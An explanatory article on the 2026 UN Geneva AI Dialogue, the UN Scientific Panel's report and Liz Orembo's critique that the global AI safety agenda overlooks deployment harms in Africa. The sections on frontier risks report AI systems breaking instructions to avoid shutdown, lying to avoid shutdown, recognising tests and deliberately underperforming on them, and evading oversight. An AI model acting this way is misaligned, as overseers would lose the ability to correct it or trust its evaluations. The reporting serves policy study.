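# The critique that the UN's Geneva AI Dialogue and the global AI safety agenda overlook harms in Africa

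## The Geneva Dialogue and the essay that answered it

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly United Nations meeting where governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss how to govern artificial intelligence. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened it by arguing that safety travels with the technology when countries align on how they test AI, measure its risks and assign responsibility. On 28 July, Liz Orembo of the policy research organisation Research ICT Africa replied in the online magazine Tech Policy Press with *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026). She argues that countries have not yet agreed what safety is, and that most international work on it measures what powerful AI models can do but misses much of the harm AI does in Africa.

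Orembo criticizes the global AI safety agenda as well as the meeting. That agenda is the international effort to define dangerous AI and test for it, and government institutes and AI companies do most of the testing. The Geneva Dialogue is one place where countries discuss this work, and it does no testing itself. Some of her criticisms apply more to the institutes than to the Dialogue.

### A forum for discussion

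Before 2026, most international talks about AI rules took place in smaller groups such as the G7, the G20 and the OECD. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) repeats a UN trade and development figure in its preliminary report that some 118 countries took no part in the major discussions. Most are in the Global South, the UN's loose term for developing countries, mainly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. An advisory body that Guterres convened in 2023 responded by recommending a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI and a recurring policy dialogue to draw on its work. Governments committed to both in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement of September 2024.

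The UN General Assembly founded the Dialogue through its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually cited as resolution 79/325, which it adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned". Its discussions are meant to advance the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and narrow digital divides between and within countries. They cover only non-military AI.

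Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans*, an explainer that Orembo wrote before the meeting, describes the Geneva Dialogue as a forum with no regulatory role and no mandate to make binding decisions. She likened it to the Internet Governance Forum, an older UN meeting whose influence comes from setting agendas and from the non-binding norms that can follow. The resolution requires only one document from each Dialogue, a summary by its two Co-Chairs. The 2026 Co-Chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published theirs in September. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, the summary gives attendance as more than 3,000 people, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a legal analysis, gives higher figures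 of 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. The Dialogue was the first forum with a General Assembly mandate in which every government could deliberate on AI governance, and it left the smaller groups' processes in place.

The next meeting, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be harder. Its Co-Chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and the Republic of Korea, must hold consultations among governments to agree "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, as the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains. At that review, the General Assembly may also decide whether the Dialogue and the panel continue on their present terms. Orembo's question about what counts as a safety problem therefore bears on a text that governments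 will soon try to agree, and she ends her essay with what African countries should do before the New York meeting.

### Where safety sat in the programme

The resolution lists seven subjects for discussion. United Nations planners sorted them into four thematic clusters, each with its own session. The session times below come from the two-day timetable on eTrade for all's page *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

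| Cluster | Subjects taken from resolution 79/325 | Session |
|---|---|---|
| AI opportunities and implications | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI | 6 July, afternoon |
| Bridging AI divides | Capacity gaps in developing countries; open-source software, open data and open models | 6 July, afternoon |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Development of safe, secure and trustworthy systems; interoperability of governance approaches | 7 July, morning |
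| Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights | Human rights in the field of AI; transparency, accountability and human oversight | 7 July, morning |

The resolution treats safe AI and interoperability as separate subjects. Interoperability means making different countries' rules, tests and risk categories compatible, so that a regulator in one country could rely on a test result from another. By joining the two subjects, the planners focused the safety session on how national frameworks fit together. Orembo complains that participants therefore spent the session on compatibility, when they should first have asked what safety is.

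Much of what Orembo wanted discussed was on the Geneva programme. Language came under the first cluster, weak technical capacity under the second and accountability for automated decisions under the fourth. But the safety and human rights sessions ran during the same hours on 7 July, so no delegate could sit through both. Someone who regards a welfare decision without appeal as a safety failure had to raise it in the safety session, which was about compatible frameworks, or argue it as a human rights matter in the other. The programme is decent evidence for Orembo's claim that the official idea of safety is narrow, but poor evidence that the UN left African concerns off the agenda.

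Participants disagreed about priorities well before July. During six months of consultations, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the UN telecommunications agency that helped run the meeting. In their September summary, the Co-Chairs found emerging convergence in four areas, but did not list safety as a separate area. According to UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the four were AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation, including interoperable approaches.

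### The Scientific Panel

The same resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel). Its main task is to write an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, which the panel presents at each Dialogue. The preliminary version came out on 1 July 2026, five days before the Geneva Dialogue, and the first comprehensive report is due in 2027. The General Assembly appointed the members in February and they first met in March, which left only about three months to hold one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, and to write the report.

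The Assembly asked the Scientific Panel to synthesise and analyse existing research, and gave it no testing role. This limit matters for Africa because the panel has nothing to synthesise if, for example, nobody has studied how a chatbot answers medical questions in a given language. The panel acknowledges that the evidence on AI's impacts comes mainly from high-income, English-language settings.

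Its remit excludes military uses of AI, as does the Dialogue's. The preliminary report does not cover autonomous weapons or malicious military uses of chemical and biological technology. Harm from military AI in an African war would therefore fall outside both UN bodies' remits, under any definition of safety.

The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments. The UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, are its Co-Chairs. Eight of the 40 come from African states, going by the countries printed beside the names in the report:

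- Girmaw Abebe Tadesse (Ethiopia)
- Awa Bousso Dramé (Cabo Verde)
- Vukosi Marivate (South Africa)
- Mennatallah El-Assady (Egypt)
- Joyce Nakatumba Nabende (Uganda)
- Tegawendé Bissyandé (Burkina Faso)
- Rita Orji (Nigeria)
- Adji Bousso Dieng (Senegal)

That is a fifth of the membership, while Africa has a little over a quarter of the UN's member states. Orembo cites the Scientific Panel's report to support her argument, because its members also concluded that AI's risks fall disproportionately on the Global South. She does not accuse the panel of ignoring Africa.

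### Orembo and her thesis

Orembo leads international and regional engagement at Research ICT Africa, which studies digital inequality, data governance and exclusion on the continent. She also sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy, chairs the Africa Tech Policy Summit and is a UN AI Fellow. With *AI Futures*, a collection of articles for the Geneva meeting, Research ICT Africa set out to frame the discussion so that Africans would not merely be responding to other people's plans. Her essay of 28 July is part of that effort. It is an argument by someone who helps make AI policy, and it reports no new data, so its factual claims need support from elsewhere.

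In her explainer before the meeting, Orembo called the Dialogue's mandate to promote interoperability an important opening for Africa, provided that African delegations arrived with a common position and insisted on the African Union's Continental AI Strategy as a reference point. In her essay after the meeting, she accepted that countries need to coordinate on AI safety, but worried about coordination around a definition that somebody else had already settled.

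She argues that the safety agenda concentrates on dangers that come from the abilities of advanced models, while many of the harms Africans face arise from how AI systems, the institutions using them and the surrounding society interact. In her view, a model can therefore pass every frontier safety test and still do harm where courts, regulators and public services are too weak to catch the failure. She concludes that Africa needs institutions that can produce their own safety evidence, and that a place in existing forums will not be enough.

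### Terms of the dispute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One example when the Scientific Panel wrote its report was Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026. Few countries make models close to the frontier. The Scientific Panel counts 59 notable AI models from institutions in the United States in 2025, 35 from those in China and 13 from the rest of the world.

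A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether a model has dangerous abilities or behaves unsafely. An evaluator might ask a model for help with a biological weapon and record whether it refuses, or tell an AI agent that a shutdown is coming and watch whether it tries to prevent the shutdown by breaking its instructions. Some systems have broken their instructions to prevent a shutdown in laboratory tests.

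An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, whatever its official name. Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

A low-resource language has little machine-readable text for training and testing AI, no matter how many people speak it. Tigrinya, for example, has 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, more than Danish, but machine translation of it is still bad enough to endanger patients.

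The terms "model risk" and "deployment risk" are Orembo's own. Model risk comes from what an AI system can do. A model that can break into a bank's computers carries this risk wherever it runs. Deployment risk arises when a particular institution uses a system on particular people. A lender's credit-scoring software may work as designed and still shut out market traders because they have no payslips.

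The two terms also tend to refer to different kinds of software, though Orembo does not dwell on this. Her model risks come from frontier general-purpose models. A credit score or a benefits decision often comes from a much narrower program built for that one task, while the Scientific Panel, like the safety institutes, focuses mostly on general-purpose systems. An institute could miss such a program simply because it never tests that kind of software, whatever its staff think about courts and rights of appeal.

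Orembo counts language failures among the deployment risks. However, the Scientific Panel reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in low-resource languages than in English, and by Orembo's own definitions this looks at least as much like a model risk. A tester can observe it in a laboratory, without involving a clinic or ministry, and an ordinary safety evaluation could detect it if run in the right language.

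## What speakers in Geneva said AI safety requires

In his speech opening the Geneva Dialogue on 6 July, Guterres argued for aligned rules. "When countries align on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility," he said, "safety travels with the technology" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). Otherwise, he warned, "a patchwork of incompatible rules" raises costs, divides the world and protects nobody. Safety was the first of his four priorities. The others were red lines, capacity and transparency.

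### How safety could travel

Guterres wanted countries to align their tests, measures of risk and rules on responsibility, but he did not explain how each would help. Suppose a British laboratory tests whether a model can break into computers. If Zambia's regulator accepts the same test, it can rely on the result without repeating the work, which matters if it has no laboratory of its own. With a common measure of risk, the regulator can also judge how bad the result is, because both countries mean the same thing by "high risk". Common rules on responsibility establish whether the developer, the local seller or the agency that used it must answer for harm after the model crosses a border. Where the rules do not match, a company may have to fill in different paperwork for every country, and a small country that cannot run its own tests gets little protection from tests done elsewhere.

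This works best for dangers that stay the same wherever the model runs, such as its ability to write a working cyberattack. A chatbot's refusal to give dangerous advice is a harder case because it may depend on the language of the question.

Guterres called for "common baselines for frontier systems", common ways to evaluate and verify risks, and a shared resolve to hold systems with global reach to high standards. Those baselines do not yet exist, so he took less agreement for granted than Orembo suggests.

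Guterres spent longer on children than on frontier systems. Under his proposed AI Child Safety Pledge, companies would test any system a child can reach for its effects on children, under independent oversight, and would not let their systems generate sexual images of children. A system would also have to stop when a child showed signs of distress and connect the child to a person who could help. The pledge addresses harms from products that children already use, so Guterres's idea of safety is wider than testing frontier models for dangerous abilities.

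Guterres raised discrimination when he discussed red lines. He said AI must never "strip away dignity or entrench discrimination", and that in high-stakes decisions in justice, healthcare or policing, a human must decide and answer for the result. These requirements would cover many of the cases that worry Orembo. But Guterres presented these issues as human rights matters, and asked countries to share tests and measures of risk in his separate remarks on safety.

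On capacity, he said nearly half a trillion dollars of private money went into AI infrastructure in 2025, and he called public investment in AI capacity for developing countries a rounding error by comparison. He asked governments to back a proposed Global Fund for AI and a network for building capacity. He used "transparency" to mean disclosing AI's environmental footprint, not explaining automated decisions to the people they affect. Companies should publish their systems' carbon emissions and their water and land use, he said, because the communities that host data centres often carry the burden without the information or the benefits.

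Guterres also warned that a handful of companies and countries hold the computing power, data and talent behind the most advanced systems, while most nations have had no say in decisions that will shape their futures. "When power imbalances are hard-wired into technology," he said, "inequality becomes part of the code." This concern is in tension with his call for alignment, because the countries with the most expertise are likely to write the tests that everybody else aligns with. Several governments raised this problem the next day.

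### The case for putting frontier risks first

People can want governments to deal with frontier risks first without thinking that everyday harms are small. They argue that AI is advancing quickly and that some mistakes cannot be reversed. A bank can withdraw a credit model if it finds that the model discriminates, but a developer that publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, cannot take them back if someone later uses the model in an attack. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to make major decisions but may have lost the chance to act by the time they have it. Bengio told UN News (2026) that AI is outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt. In one study that the Panel cites, the length of software tasks that leading AI agents can finish doubled every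 four to seven months.

The Scientific Panel is especially worried about deception, which it defines as a system systematically misleading people or other AI agents about what it knows, plans or can do. It reports that some models lied to avoid a shutdown, and that models may recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Together, deception and evaluation awareness undermine safety testing, which is useful only if a model behaves in the test as it will in use. A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities could deliberately do badly, on a person's instruction or on its own, and evaluators would then report it as safer than it is.

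This matters for Guterres's mechanism because if many countries rely on one shared test and a model can fool it, they all get the same false assurance. Researchers are working on a partial solution, which is to look inside the model for signs of deception, but outsiders can do this only if the company gives them deeper access than most now get.

The most concrete evidence of real capability concerns cyberattacks. Within weeks, advanced models in testing, including Claude Mythos Preview, found many previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, which defenders could repair or attackers could exploit. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets of data. The models also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in code that automated testing tools had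 run five million times without detecting it. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which an AI agent must reproduce a known vulnerability, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year.

Loss of control is a less settled risk. The Scientific Panel reports a growing number of cases of AI agents violating their instructions, and says that current oversight cannot reliably detect a model that hides its abilities or intentions. AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code. According to the UN's automatic transcript of a press briefing on 1 July, Bengio described how this could lead to runaway progress, in which each AI helps build a successor that is even better at building AI. He called this one plausible scenario among several. He said some people at AI companies think it could be as little as 18 months or two years away, but he was agnostic about the timing.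 He also said that societies have not prepared for the fast scenario, and that sensible policy has to work in all the scenarios.

Company secrecy strengthens the case for government testing. Developers set their own thresholds for holding back a dangerous model, and no outside body verifies them. Government experts mostly see the test data that companies choose to share. The Scientific Panel compares this unfavourably with medicines and aircraft, where independent assessors check the maker's work. It concludes that assurance of AI safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. African governments that buy access to these models also rely on that goodwill.

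Ressa told reporters at the same briefing that the report reflected the minimum level of concern among the members, since they all had to agree on it and the most contested findings needed the most evidence. That is a fair reason to take it seriously. But the Scientific Panel also lists the use of AI by non-state groups to make biological weapons among its evidence gaps, because the extent of the risk is poorly understood. And for several of its main claims about testing and governance, it cites the *International AI Safety Report*, a separate review that Bengio also leads, so the two documents do not support each other fully independently.

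### Why frontier risks could hurt poorer countries most

At the briefing, Bengio argued that countries must tackle AI risks together because misuse such as cyberattacks is "not limited by borders". This is partly because countries use the same software. Most of the world's servers run on Linux, and the Scientific Panel reports that a frontier model used publicly known Linux flaws to develop reliable ways for an ordinary user to take full control of a machine. Such an attack would work equally well on hospital servers in Malawi and Canada.

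The defences are much less evenly spread. With help from advanced models, Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. A ministry with two IT staff and old software might take months to install fixes like these, and attackers can use a published fix to learn where the flaw was. A government without access to the strongest models also has to wait for others to find and fix flaws in the software it depends on.

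The Scientific Panel likewise concludes that the Global South is disproportionately vulnerable to AI misuse because it has less local resilience and less capacity to limit the damage. The panel says, for example, that safeguards designed for other markets may not catch an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language.

The reasoning is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The Scientific Panel's source for the claim that poorer countries are more vulnerable is a multilingual dataset of cultural stereotypes, which has no obvious bearing on defence against cyberattacks. The Panel repeats the claim in its security chapter, with other references, and adds reliance on foreign software as a cause. It does not compare actual losses in richer and poorer countries. Nor does it weigh weaker defences against the possibility that a country with fewer connected systems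 might offer attackers fewer targets.

Bengio also argued that the pace of AI progress will affect how unequally power is distributed among countries. If progress stops soon, countries that are behind will catch up quickly and the technology will be spread more equally. If it continues at an exponential rate, the gap will probably grow, and economic strength, military strength and influence over public opinion could all become tools of domination. He did not think that most countries in the Global South could manage this alone. On this view, an African government has as much reason as an American one to care how fast frontier AI improves.

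Both arguments give African governments a reason to want frontier testing, but they do not show that testing would protect them. A laboratory in London can discover that a model is good at breaking into Linux servers, but someone in Lilongwe still has to patch the servers there. If weak local defences make frontier risks worse in poor countries, much of the remedy is to strengthen those defences.

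### Governments that wanted rules to fit together

A facilitator from the World Intellectual Property Organization opened the safety session on 7 July by comparing AI rules to electrical plugs. Countries have different sockets, but a traveller's laptop still works with an adapter. The facilitator said that making all countries' rules identical was neither realistic nor entirely necessary. These remarks come from the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, an automatic transcript that the UN does not treat as an official record.

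Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital technology, then listed problems that arise when countries' AI rules are incompatible. Companies can move their work to countries with weak oversight. When an AI product passes through several countries, it becomes hard to tell whose law applies to the harm it does. Small firms and researchers in low-income countries may be unable to afford to comply with several sets of rules. Governments with little capacity may have to adopt a dominant framework that does not suit local conditions, or risk losing access to trade, investment and data. Gill used this last point to argue for compatible rules, but critics of the big countries' standards were making a very similar point.

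Some speakers pointed to systems that already work. An official from the European Data Protection Supervisor cited aviation, where the same safety rules apply in Kabul and New York. Celeste Saulo, who heads the World Meteorological Organization, said that countries have exchanged weather data through common standards for more than 150 years. She said they trust this data because meteorologists can compare a forecast with the weather that followed. AI testers often have no such check. Nobody can wait for a biological attack to find out whether a model's risk score was right, and a country that wants to know whether a model works in its clinics needs people there to record what happens.

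Japan's representative described an attempt to match two sets of guidance for advanced AI. One came from the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary scheme that began in the G7, and the other from the Southeast Asian group ASEAN. Officials found many more similarities than gaps, and attributed many of the gaps to social and cultural differences.

Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company that works in many countries, said his company had built an AI model to match up the requirements of different laws and standards, which proved harder than it expected. He gave the example of transparency, which under an international standard means that a company can explain how its model works, but under the European Union's AI Act means that it can produce evidence such as system logs. A company can satisfy one rule and fail the other, even though they have much the same purpose. Ahmed concluded that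 a shared vocabulary would not be enough and that people would have to match the rules control by control.

An adviser to the United Arab Emirates' foreign ministry said that no two regulators mean the same thing by high-risk AI. She also pointed to gaps within countries, where a government may watch AI in banking closely because it already regulates banks, while nobody oversees AI in a sector that never had a regulator. Common international tests would not fill these gaps, which she thought were easier to fix than disagreements between countries. She added that without a shared system for reporting incidents, regulators elsewhere may not learn of a failure in one country before it happens again.

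Compatibility also depends on which countries take part. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) describes the United States as absent from the Geneva meeting or marginal to it. Most notable models are American, so a common baseline for frontier systems would have little effect without American companies. Aneja and Gupta, who work at the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, add that neither the Dialogue nor the Scientific Panel's report did much to identify who is responsible for harms, although responsibility was one of the three things Guterres wanted countries to align.

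### Governments that asked who writes the rules

Orembo describes the safety session as having three camps: scientists who warned about deceptive frontier models, a "middle bloc" that wanted compatible systems, and governments from the Global South that argued over power and capacity. In the speeches, these camps overlap, since most of the governments that complained about who sets standards also wanted standards to be compatible.

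| Government | On compatible rules | On who sets them |
|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica | Wants a minimum level of interoperability before the 2027 Dialogue | Countries and companies with the most computing power influence which risks get measured |
| Pakistan | Supports interoperability as a bridge between systems | A small number of states and firms set the benchmarks |
| Bangladesh | Wants dialogue to harmonise governance approaches | A few countries should not write rules for the many |
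| Brazil | Supports convergence "where appropriate", with room for national rules | Developing countries should help shape the rules |
| Ethiopia | Wants shared terms and compatible standards, without one global law | All countries need a fair chance to contribute |
| South Africa | Warns that fragmented rules overlap and conflict | Wants governance to be more inclusive |
| Latvia | Wants minimum compatibility on data origins and incident reports | Every country should take part in evaluation as an equal |

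The overlap is clearest in the remarks of Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora. ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* confirms that she co-chaired the session. As Orembo accurately reports, she said, "Concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence." She reasoned that whoever has the most computing power also has the most influence over which benchmarks people accept, which languages they test and whose certificates they trust.

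Bogantes proposed "minimal viable interoperability", a common system meant to let more countries produce evidence, so that it is less concentrated. Before the New York meeting, countries would agree on terminology, comparable risk categories, documentation, incident reports and ways to test AI in several languages. Later they could begin to recognise each other's tests and audits. She wanted each country to bring in the rules at a pace its institutions could manage. She said a system that assumed every country had advanced networks and specialist regulators would reproduce inequality, noting that 5G covered 12% of the population in Africa, compared with 70% in Asia-Pacific.

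Orembo's account of Pakistan is also accurate. Its delegate said that a few states and firms set the standards for trustworthy AI, through national safety institutes in which most of the world has no voice. The resulting standards would be "exported rather than shared". The delegate then made what may be the sharpest objection to Guterres's mechanism: "A nation cannot trust what it cannot assess." A developing country that can neither run a test nor check how someone else ran it has to take the result on trust. Pakistan therefore wanted countries to treat the capacity to evaluate AI as part of safety, and to fund it through shared tools and pooled expertise.

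Orembo writes that a South African speaker demanded frameworks that reflect the realities of developing countries, but the United Nations transcript contains no such demand. In it, the delegate praises existing frameworks for setting a shared baseline and warns that pursuing digital sovereignty could create "regulatory silos and uneven standards". This position sounds more like that of Orembo's middle bloc. However, the transcription software seems to have dropped part of the speech. The text jumps from AI in defence to a sentence beginning "Otherwise", and the missing words may well include the demand Orembo describes.

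The warning about models that deceive people does not appear in this session's transcript either. It is in the Scientific Panel's report, and Bengio and Ressa had both repeated it on 1 July. The scientists in the safety session mostly talked about evidence. Two members of the Scientific Panel said that evaluators should look at the whole deployed system, including its tools, users and surroundings. One of them, Qinghua Lu, also called for evidence from real use after release. This is fairly close to what Orembo wants. The lead writer of the *International AI Safety Report* made the fullest case for taking frontier risks seriously, saying that nobody could dismiss them as speculative any longer.

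Although the session focused on compatibility, several speakers questioned what safety means. Pakistan asked who defines it and in whose interest. Brazil's delegate said that safe AI was a political, social and developmental matter as well as a technical one, and listed decisions about credit, public services and jobs among those that need human control. Sam Gregory of WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, said that people hear "safe" and think of catastrophic risk, but that the most widespread harm, a world in which nobody can tell what is real, is already here. A representative of UN offices in five countries, including Angola and Eswatini, asked for judges, regulators and civil servants who can oversee AI.

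The speakers did not debate these points. Panellists had three minutes each, and the organisers switched off microphones when time ran out. The audience took part mainly by talking to a stranger for four minutes and then writing a note on a slip of paper. Africa's part was small. The chairs called four African governments to speak from the floor. South Africa and Ethiopia came forward, but Botswana and Togo did not. Several countries from other regions also missed their turn. An Indian researcher could not get a visa in time, so a colleague read her statement on reporting AI incidents.

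In their closing remarks, Bogantes and her co-chair, Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, asked for independent testing, incident reports and evaluations that cover more languages and cultures. Finlay said that interoperability was necessary for safety but not sufficient, and that it should reflect frameworks from the world's majority as well as from a few powerful nations. Neither mentioned cyberattacks, biological weapons or models that deceive their testers. Any evidence that the global safety agenda concentrates too heavily on those dangers would therefore have to come from the institutes and companies that do the testing.

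## Orembo's argument that the safety agenda misses African harms

Orembo wrote an opinion essay and did not number her steps. Put in order, her argument runs like this:

1. Countries cannot properly align their AI tests, risk measures and rules on responsibility until they agree on what safety is, and they do not yet agree.
2. Most international safety work measures model risk, meaning what powerful AI systems can do.
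3. Many of the harms AI does in Africa are deployment risks, which depend on who uses a system and on whom.
4. The usual safety rules work only where courts, regulators, journalists and others can act on a disclosed fault, and many African countries are short of such institutions.
5. A model can therefore pass every frontier safety test and still do harm when someone deploys it elsewhere.

She concludes that coordination "around an incomplete definition of safety risks scaling the world's blind spots".

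Orembo calls the frontier risks of deception, biological and chemical attacks, cyber operations and loss of human control "legitimate concerns" that deserve serious attention. Someone who worries mainly about these risks could accept all five steps. However, she does not say how governments should divide a limited number of evaluators between these risks and harms in Africa, and such a reader would probably start to disagree with her there.

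### Agreeing on a test without agreeing on safety

Several delegates in Geneva made clear that countries disagree about what safety covers, and the argument continued at the General Assembly in September. Governments there asked that efforts to make AI safer not deepen existing technological divides, according to Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*. Pakistan backed calls to pace frontier AI development but warned that pacing must not become "a new form of gatekeeping".

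Countries can still adopt shared tests before they settle the definition of safety. Two governments can use the same test of whether a model helps people break into computers, even if only one of them thinks that safety also covers welfare decisions. They need to agree only about that one danger, and most already do. Concern for poorer countries can also be a reason to align quickly. Virginia Dignum, a professor at Umeå University who moderated the first panel of the Geneva safety session, said that in other fields fragmentation has created gaps that "harm the least resourced first". She argued for shared standards of evidence on those grounds, according to the United Nations transcript.

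A weaker version of Orembo's claim is more defensible, namely that partial agreement becomes dangerous when people assume it covers everything. Costa Rica's science minister proposed that countries should eventually recognise each other's tests and certificates. Under such a system, a laboratory could certify that a model gives no useful help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a ministry in another country could see the word "certified" and buy the model to screen benefit claims. The laboratory would have done its job, but nobody would have checked whether the model was suitable for screening claims.

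One simple precaution would be to state on the certificate what the tests left out. Sara Hooker, co-founder of the AI company Adaption Labs, suggested something similar at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to Digital Watch's record of one session, *From Technical Safety to Societal Impact* (2026), she wanted model providers to report which languages they had covered and what they had not tested, since no system is safe for everyone. Such a statement would warn the ministry, but somebody would still have to do the missing tests.

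### Why the same software can do more harm in one country

Orembo writes that risk is "relational" and does not come from code alone. She means that a system's danger depends on its connections with the institution that runs it and the people it affects, so the danger can change even if the code doesn't. Dignum made much the same claim in New Delhi, saying that AI systems do harm because they are embedded in institutional, economic and political systems, not only because of flaws in the model.

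An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Welfare agencies in two countries use the same software to make 100,000 decisions each, every one about a different person. The software gets 2% of them wrong, which is 2,000 errors per country. In the country with a good appeals system, officials correct 90% of the errors, leaving 200 people harmed. In the other, officials correct 10%, leaving 1,800 people harmed.

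The calculation is:

people still harmed = decisions × error rate × share of errors that nobody corrects

| Illustrative case | Error rate | Errors | Share corrected | People still harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good appeals | 2% | 2,000 | 90% | 200 |
| Poor appeals | 2% | 2,000 | 10% | 1,800 |
| Poor appeals, and software that suits the population badly | 6% | 6,000 | 10% | 5,400 |

A laboratory can estimate the software's error rate, but testing the software cannot show how many errors an agency will correct. The country with poor appeals would need to cut the error rate from 2% to about 0.22% to reduce the number of people harmed to 200 through better software alone. The last row shows the effect of a higher error rate as well, which may occur in a new country if, for instance, the developers trained the software on people with different records. The two factors multiply, so that country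 has 27 times as many people harmed as the country with good appeals.

Such harm could go unnoticed if the agencies count only the errors they correct. With the same figures, if the software gets 2% wrong in both places, the country with good appeals will record 1,800 errors and the country with poor appeals 200. The software will look nine times as accurate in the second country, even though it leaves nine times as many people harmed there. Orembo says deployment risks are "systematically under-measured", and blames this on countries' inability to test imported systems. But weak appeals could hide the harm even in a country that had a good testing laboratory.

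The example simplifies real life in ways that mostly understate the harm. It assumes that a correction undoes the damage, but a family that waits eight months for its benefits may already have lost its home. It also counts only mistakes, so it leaves out people shut out by credit software that correctly applies a payslip rule.

In New Delhi, Yannis Ioannidis, the president of ACM, an international society for computing professionals, separated the safety of AI from the safety of its use and said there was "no social issue in the safety of the technology itself". He would let technical work go ahead freely but regulate the data that goes into a system and how people use it. He emphasizes deployment even more than Orembo does. His view is hard to reconcile with the danger, which Orembo accepts, that models may deceive their testers before anyone deploys them. By saying "alone", Orembo leaves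 room for faults in the software as well as in the institution.

If risk is relational, though, frontier dangers must be relational too. A model's skill at cyberattacks does more damage where nobody has patched the servers, so Orembo's two categories are less separate than she suggests. They are more useful as a guide to where to look for evidence, in a laboratory or in the places where people use the system. She could have strengthened her case by pointing out that even a government that cared only about cyberattacks would need to study local institutions to know how much danger it was in.

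### Slow harms and the word "existential"

Orembo says that deployment risks may look ordinary elsewhere but are "existential" in Africa, especially because of their "slow violence", or harm that builds up gradually. Her examples are credit scoring that shuts out informal workers, a digital identity scheme that people cannot really refuse, automated welfare decisions that people cannot appeal, and medical translation that fails in a language nobody tested.

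In AI safety, an existential risk usually means one that threatens humanity's survival or permanently ruins its future. Orembo is writing about threats to particular people's lives and livelihoods. A trader who cannot borrow may be unable to restock, and may then lose the stall and have no other income. It is reasonable to call that harm existential for the household, but it is not on the same scale as the end of civilisation, and Orembo's argument does not depend on treating them as equal.

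Slow harms are easier to miss, though not necessarily more severe. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology keep databases of AI incidents, and that companies selling high-risk systems in the European Union will have to report serious ones. These records are best suited to events with a clear date, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice. A trader who fails to get a loan for five years may never appear in them, and may not know that software made the decision.

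The Scientific Panel acknowledges that existing evidence on how AI affects individuals and societies consists of snapshots, such as case studies and documented harms, and does not capture "the cumulative trajectory". This is decent support for Orembo's view that slow harms escape notice. It does not show how severe those harms are or how many Africans suffer them, and Orembo gives no figures for either.

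### Safety rules that need institutions behind them

Orembo argues that safety proposals take for granted working courts, data protection authorities with real power, reliable electricity and internet access, formal jobs that leave records, and a press and civil society strong enough to expose failures. All of these except electricity and internet access are institutions that help turn a disclosed fault into a remedy.

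Orembo says that transparency reports, risk tiers and voluntary commitments have little effect without strong supporting institutions. Suppose a company admits in a transparency report that its credit software often misjudges people who have no payslips. In a country with strong institutions, a journalist may write about the admission, a regulator may order changes and a rejected applicant may win compensation. Elsewhere the report may have no effect. Similarly, a risk tier is a legal category, such as "high risk", that brings stricter duties, but those duties mean little if nobody inspects the companies.

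She adds that a rule moved to a weaker setting may work "with other new harms", but does not say what these would be. Samuel Segun, a researcher at the Global Centre on AI Governance, has described one possible example. He warned against copying the European Union's AI Act without adapting it, according to EthicsLab's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025), an account of a webinar held by a University of Cape Town research group. He said that unenforced legislation can give an illusion of protection while the harm continues. Such a law might leave a country worse off than having no law, if it persuades people that somebody is already dealing with the problem.

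Some of the best evidence that AI depends on institutions is a successful screening program in India. The Scientific Panel describes how AI helped screen more than 600,000 people there for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The program saved thousands of at-risk patients from preventable blindness because a care network already existed to treat them. Without clinics to refer patients to, equally accurate software would have diagnosed them correctly but done little else for them. The panel concludes that where data systems, regulation, accountability and institutional capacity are missing, making AI available has produced "limited, uneven or harmful results".

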